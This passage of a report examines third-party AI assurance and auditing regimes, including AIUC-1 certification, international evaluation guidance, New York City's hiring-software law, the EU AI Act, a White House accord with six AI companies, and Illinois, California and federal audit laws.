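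Zeltser, a security executive, also objects that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, which gives the vendor a lot of freedom in deciding what to submit. The vendor also picks its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares the arrangement to the credit ratings that banks paid for before 2008, because AIUC also sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they lose money if a certified agent causes a loss. Within the limits of the policy, that is a better incentive than UL's capped liability. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers could create false confidence.

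### The UK's plan

In September 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance. The department considered certifying professionals, certifying the processes they use and accrediting the firms that employ them. It chose to begin with the professionals, partly because standards for AI assurance were not yet mature. It planned to bring professional and standards bodies together to write a voluntary code of ethics, followed by a skills framework and guidance on the information that assurance firms need from their clients. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

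The order makes sense because an accreditation body can't judge whether a firm applies a method properly until there is an agreed method. But a code of ethics and a list of skills only help a buyer judge the assessor, not the quality of a particular test. The UK has since contributed to guidance on the tests themselves through a network of government AI institutes.

### Is the testing standardised enough?

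Laboratories normally earn accreditation for particular test methods, so that two competent laboratories would get roughly the same result from the same product. AI testing is some way from that consistency. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out best practice for outside evaluators. The Network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan, Kenya and the UK.

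Much of the guidance would help an auditor. Evaluators should keep the full logs, including those of any AI model that scored the answers, and record the model version, the company that served it, the version of the test code and all settings. They should label each log as a trial run, a development run or the final test. An auditor could then see how many times the evaluator ran the test before reporting a score. The Network also considers it best practice for evaluators to agree on their methods and have them reviewed before testing begins.

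Evaluators often adjust their instructions to a model to get its best performance. If they do this on the tasks used for the reported score, the score comes out too high. The Network suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for adjustment and keeping the other 20 to 30% for the final score, but a score from fewer tasks is less precise. With 500 tasks, 100 to 150 would be left for the final score, and the margin of error on a 72% score would grow from about four percentage points either way (at 95% confidence) to between seven and nine.

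The number of tasks in a test matters a great deal if a certificate depends on a pass mark. Suppose the mark is 70% and the assistant would solve 72% of an unlimited supply of such tasks. With 500 tasks drawn at random, it would fail by chance about one time in seven. With 125 tasks, it would fail nearly one time in three. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks usually matters more, so the remedy is to write more tasks or to allow for the margin of error when setting the pass mark.

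The larger difficulty is that the guidance leaves many choices to evaluators. The Network asks them to document and justify choices such as how hard the model should reason, how many attempts it gets and whether its safeguards are on. Two evaluators could follow the guidance and publish quite different scores for the same model. An auditor could confirm that both had kept proper records but could not say which score was right. The Network also advises checking early results against the developer's figures and investigating large discrepancies. This is a good way to catch a faulty set-up, but if evaluators search for errors only when they disagree with the developer, their published results will tend to match the developer's.

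The guidance also covers only tests that a computer scores automatically, and excludes the interpretation of results. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave and, for the most part, tests of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to those too. It therefore largely excludes the kind of testing that AIUC-1 relies on. The Network leaves some basic questions open, including whether a cheaper version of a test is good practice and what an evaluator with little money should do first.

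NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a general framework for choosing tests. It deliberately does not prescribe technical methods, because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast. NIST accepts that some objectives can't be evaluated rigorously enough for a high-assurance engagement, and that some characteristics of large language models probably can't be established with complete certainty.

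NIST plans to submit its draft to the committee that represents the United States in ISO and IEC's work on AI. If that committee proposes the draft and the international committee takes it up, the text will go through the usual negotiations, in which NIST will have no more influence than any other contributor. At least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve the text before it can be published as an international standard. The published standard would still be a framework, not a test that a laboratory could run.

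For now, a certifier could reasonably certify that a laboratory had run a fixed set of questions on a named model and kept proper records. Certifying that a model is safe, or competent at software engineering, would require an agreed way to measure those things, which neither document provides.

### When the model changes

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not cover a particular model, so it remains valid when a developer updates its model. If major releases come about 110 days apart, a developer could replace its main model about ten times during the certificate's three-year term. Auditors would check each year whether the company still followed its procedures, but a new model could be considerably worse than the old one without affecting the certificate.

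A product certificate is easier to invalidate. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certified company may have to report changes to the product. UL Solutions requires customers to report every change to the product, as well as changes such as a new owner or a different place of development, and then decides whether a new assessment is necessary. If a customer fails to report a change, the certificate becomes invalid and the customer must stop using it. UL relies heavily on customers' honesty, though it may also make unannounced inspections. UL can also end a certificate early by revising its own requirements.

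These rules suit a product that changes once a year better than they suit an AI system. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC lists the changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent, including a new model or safety setting, different instructions, access to another tool, a higher spending limit, more customers and a newly discovered ability. A busy company might make several of these changes in a week. AIUC recommends repeating only the affected tests if the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. That is easy to show for a spending limit but rarely easy for a new model.

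The company may not know about the change, because many products run on another developer's model. The Network warns that a provider can alter how it serves a model in ways that are hard to detect from overall scores. AIUC's quarterly tests limit how long such a change can go unnoticed, but an agent could still run on an untested model for nearly three months. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the results of the latest quarterly test and to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered.

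## What do laws and agreements require?

Companies buy most AI certificates voluntarily. A few governments now require some kind of outside check, and in September 2026 six AI companies promised the White House they would bring in outside auditors. New York City's law on hiring software is the oldest of the government requirements with a record of how it worked.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to score or rank job applicants or staff seeking promotion. An independent auditor must examine the software for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity in the year before the employer uses it. The employer must then publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. Under the city's rules, auditors are not independent if they helped build, sell or use the software, if they work for the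 employer or the vendor, or if they have a financial interest in either. The employer or the vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

Much of the auditor's work is arithmetic. Suppose a tool passes 200 of 500 men (40%) and 120 of 400 women (30%). The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.75. US federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer may publish this ratio and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant could still sue under discrimination law.

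This "bias audit" is an evaluation despite its name, because the auditor produces the number and nobody else checks it. If the employer left 30 rejected women out of the records it supplied, the women's selection rate would rise to 32% and the ratio to 0.81. An auditor who accepted the records as complete would not notice the omission.

In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit results from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some probably don't use such software, and the city's rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor in the decision or can overrule a person's conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that description and doesn't have to publish its decision. Wright and colleagues call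 the result "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law. An employer that dislikes its ratios also has a reason to decide that the rules don't cover its tool.

The city could have investigated without complaints, but it mostly waited for them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city department had received two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

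The law's weaknesses made each other worse. Enforcement depended on complaints from applicants, but a system like that will receive few, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them. The fines were also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Stricter rules on auditors' independence would have changed little, because most of the employers in the study had published no audit.

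### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as "high-risk", along with systems for purposes such as marking exams and judging creditworthiness. Suppliers of these systems must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. In most cases they check their own compliance and sign a declaration. A supplier may also conclude that its system poses no significant risk and is exempt from these requirements, as long as it documents its reasons. New York, by contrast, requires an outsider to examine hiring software but sets no standard for it to meet.

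Outside examiners, called notified bodies, assess AI systems mainly in two situations. The first is when the supplier of a biometric system, such as face recognition, has not fully applied the official European standards. The second is when the AI is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs outside certification under existing safety law. National governments designate notified bodies. They must be independent of the supplier and its competitors and may not sell them advice, but the supplier normally chooses and pays the notified body.

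For a biometric system, the notified body reviews the supplier's quality management and technical documents. If the supplier's tests don't convince the notified body, it can demand more evidence or run its own tests, and as a last resort it can ask for access to the model. This is an audit in the strict sense because someone else checks the supplier's own testing.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date of its high-risk rules for most systems and August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

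General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate rules since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the tests that developers run themselves. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if, for example, it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if it has already shown that a similar model is safe. The developer reports to the Commission's AI Office, so regulators learn much more than the public.

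This part of the code adds a second evaluator but not an auditor. If the outside evaluator and the developer disagree about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the code does not appoint anyone to review both sets of records. However, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, and it has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

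1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It gives particular attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
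4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and sees that the company deals with the problems.

This closely resembles the Three Lines Model of corporate governance, with outsiders added. The description of the layers does not include publication, although the signatories expect the layers to give customers and the public confidence.

The accord is much vaguer about the outsider, who may be an "auditor or evaluator." On paper both have the same job, since either must assess the company's controls. But a company could hire a laboratory under the first layer to test each new model for dangerous biological knowledge, then hire the same laboratory under the third layer to assess whether those tests work. The laboratory would be independent of the company but would be reviewing its own work.

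Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, complains that the accord does not define who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different rigour. Anthropic, for instance, might count its arrangement with Accenture towards the promise, even though the two companies also run a joint business group. National Law Review notes that the accord also sets no technical standards for the assessment, imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge. Trump called it morally binding and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, said that AI companies should police themselves.

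Breaking the promise could still have legal consequences. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that breaks a public promise. He also notes that companies may choose any auditor, licensed or not. The Commission would have the easiest case against a company that hired no auditor. It would be hard to show that a company with a lenient auditor had broken such a general promise.

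#### The dates set in December

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House met the six companies and published some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

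The deadline for hiring the auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the controls must meet, so an auditor who begins in December may have little to compare the controls with. The auditor might also help write the standards, which would be useful, but the auditor would then be partly reviewing their own advice in the first audit.

The wording has also changed. In September the outsider's task was to check the company's controls. In December, according to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". That sounds more like evaluation, though a company could reasonably read it either way. This may only be loose drafting, but testing a model every month would give the board quite different information from checking whether the company's own alarms work.

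### Illinois

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026 and is the first American state law to require yearly outside audits of AI developers. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that the heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Outsiders can estimate both figures for the biggest companies, so it would be harder for a developer than for a New York employer to decide quietly that the law doesn't apply.

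From 2028 each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The framework has to describe, among other things:

- the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model dangerous
- the safeguards it applies, and how it decides whether they are good enough to release the model
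- how it protects unreleased models from theft
- how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them
- how it manages risks from using its own models internally

The developer also has to follow the framework. According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit provisions are the main difference between the Illinois law and similar laws in California and New York. The key clause, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires the developer to retain a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a step from self-reporting to verification.

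Illinois comes closer than the accord to separating evaluation from auditing. A developer decides how much outside evaluation it wants and need only describe its approach in its framework, but it must undergo a separate audit every year. The audit clause itself does not require the auditor to be a different firm from the one that did the evaluations.

Lawyers disagree about whether the state will see the full audit reports. Hunton writes that developers must publish the reports and send them to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, "summarized and appropriately redacted". According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the public gets a redacted summary but the state receives the full report. Giving the state the full report would be much better, because officials could see whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an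 embarrassing finding.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-2, the level at which auditors rerun a company's tests, costs at least about $1 million. A developer that considered only the money might therefore risk a first fine, but the companies covered also care about their reputation, and Anthropic supported the bill. From 2027, a year before the audits begin, the law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. An auditor's report could later help expose such statements.

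Sources disagree about whether New York State's frontier AI law, which dates from December 2025, requires an independent audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that it requires one, when a developer becomes large enough to qualify. Latham & Watkins find no comparable audit duty in the law. DLA Piper's comparison fits Latham's reading better, and Cooley also groups New York with the laws that rely on developers' own disclosures.

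### Other states and Congress

Kalkar and colleagues summarise several other laws on who may examine AI systems. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" to the state's Government Operations Agency, and organisations that want to work as IVOs need the designation by 2028. But SB 813 does not require AI companies to use an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

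California has begun to organise a supply of examiners without requiring developers to use them, while Illinois requires audits but, as far as the audit clause shows, does not license auditors. Illinois developers could choose firms from California's lists, although the auditors' register will not be complete until a year after the first Illinois audits are due. California also comes closest to treating IVOs and auditors as different occupations, because it has a separate list for each. A firm that does both kinds of work would presumably have to join both lists.

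Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, sets up a small pilot in which the state can select up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems. They assess the systems against standards set by the state rather than by the developer or the IVO. Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would work, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for them.

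Two federal proposals would go further. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have IVOs assess the most advanced models for catastrophic risk. NIST's AI centre would issue most of the IVOs' licences. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to have IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce verify every six months that the developer is reducing catastrophic risks. Major releases come about 110 days apart, so one or two new models would typically appear between assessments.

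Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these measures focus on a few frontier companies and catastrophic risks. They argue that the need for a check depends on how people use a model, since the same model may screen job applicants in one company and draft emails in another. None of the frontier laws would cover the hypothetical school tutor that accepts wrong answers from insistent pupils. But legislators have a practical reason to start with frontier companies, because a law that covers a handful of developers needs far fewer auditors.

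### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom or what it covers | Who examines | Against what | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers' hiring software | An independent auditor whom the employer or vendor chooses | A set formula with no pass mark | Evaluation, under the name "audit" |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | The system | Its supplier | The Act's requirements | Self-check |
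| EU AI Act, some biometric systems and regulated products | The system or product | A notified body | The Act's requirements and any product-safety law | Audit, with tests if necessary |
| EU code of practice | The most capable general-purpose models | The developer and independent external evaluators | The risks in the developer's assessment | Evaluation |
| White House accord | Six signatories | An external "auditor or evaluator" | What the company intends its controls to do | Either |
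| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A third party, every year | The Act's rules, including the developer's own framework | Audit |
| California SB 813 | Nobody, unless they volunteer | A state-designated IVO | The IVO's documented methods | Mainly evaluation |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (pilot) | AI systems in the pilot | Up to five IVOs that the state selects | Standards that the state sets | Mainly evaluation |
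| Federal discussion draft | Frontier models | Licensed IVOs | Catastrophic risk | Mainly evaluation |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Large frontier developers | Licensed IVOs, every six months | Whether the developer is reducing catastrophic risks | Probably both |

The Gujarat experiment took the choice of examiner away from the company. Among the instruments in the table, perhaps only Connecticut's pilot does this, because the state selects the IVOs. None of the instruments has a pooled fund to pay examiners.

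### Compliance with the company's own rules

Under Illinois law, and more loosely under the accord, the examiner checks whether a company has followed its own plans. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, which give a beginner some useful help towards a biological weapon but could not guide anyone through the whole process. The first developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that gives a beginner useful help, and the second only for a model that could guide a beginner through the whole process. If the first installs its safeguards two weeks late, the auditor must report a breach, while the second gets a clean report without installing any.

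A company that makes stricter promises looks worse in an audit, so every company has a reason to promise less. Readers who see only that a developer "passed its independent safety audit" may misjudge which model is safer. The frameworks will be public, so readers can compare the promises, but few customers will read several long documents to find out what a pass means.

There are still good reasons for this design. Nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a model is safe, but an auditor can find out whether a company did what it wrote down. TechNet, an industry group, opposed the Illinois audits because private firms would be making "highly subjective" judgements, WTOP News reports. That objection would be much stronger if the law told auditors to decide whether a model was safe. National Law Review adds that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete as AI changes. This kind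 of audit can also catch a company ignoring its own limits under commercial pressure, which is dangerous whether or not the limits were well chosen.

Judging compliance sometimes depends on measuring the model. If a framework requires safeguards once a model reaches some threshold, the auditor has to know whether the model has reached it. METR and Anthropic disagreed on such a question in November, when METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. An Illinois auditor could accept the developer's measurement, check the records behind it or commission a new test. Accepting the measurement would be quick but would leave the most important question to the company. How thorough the audits are will depend a good deal on which option auditors choose and what the Attorney General accepts.

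An auditor who applied the IAASB's test of suitable criteria, which comes from accounting practice, could refuse to give an opinion on a threshold so vague that no model could be shown to cross it. But the Illinois audit clause names no auditing standard, so a developer could look for an auditor with lower expectations. A developer can also loosen its framework after an audit. It has 30 days to publish any material change, and the next auditor would presumably assess the developer against the new version.
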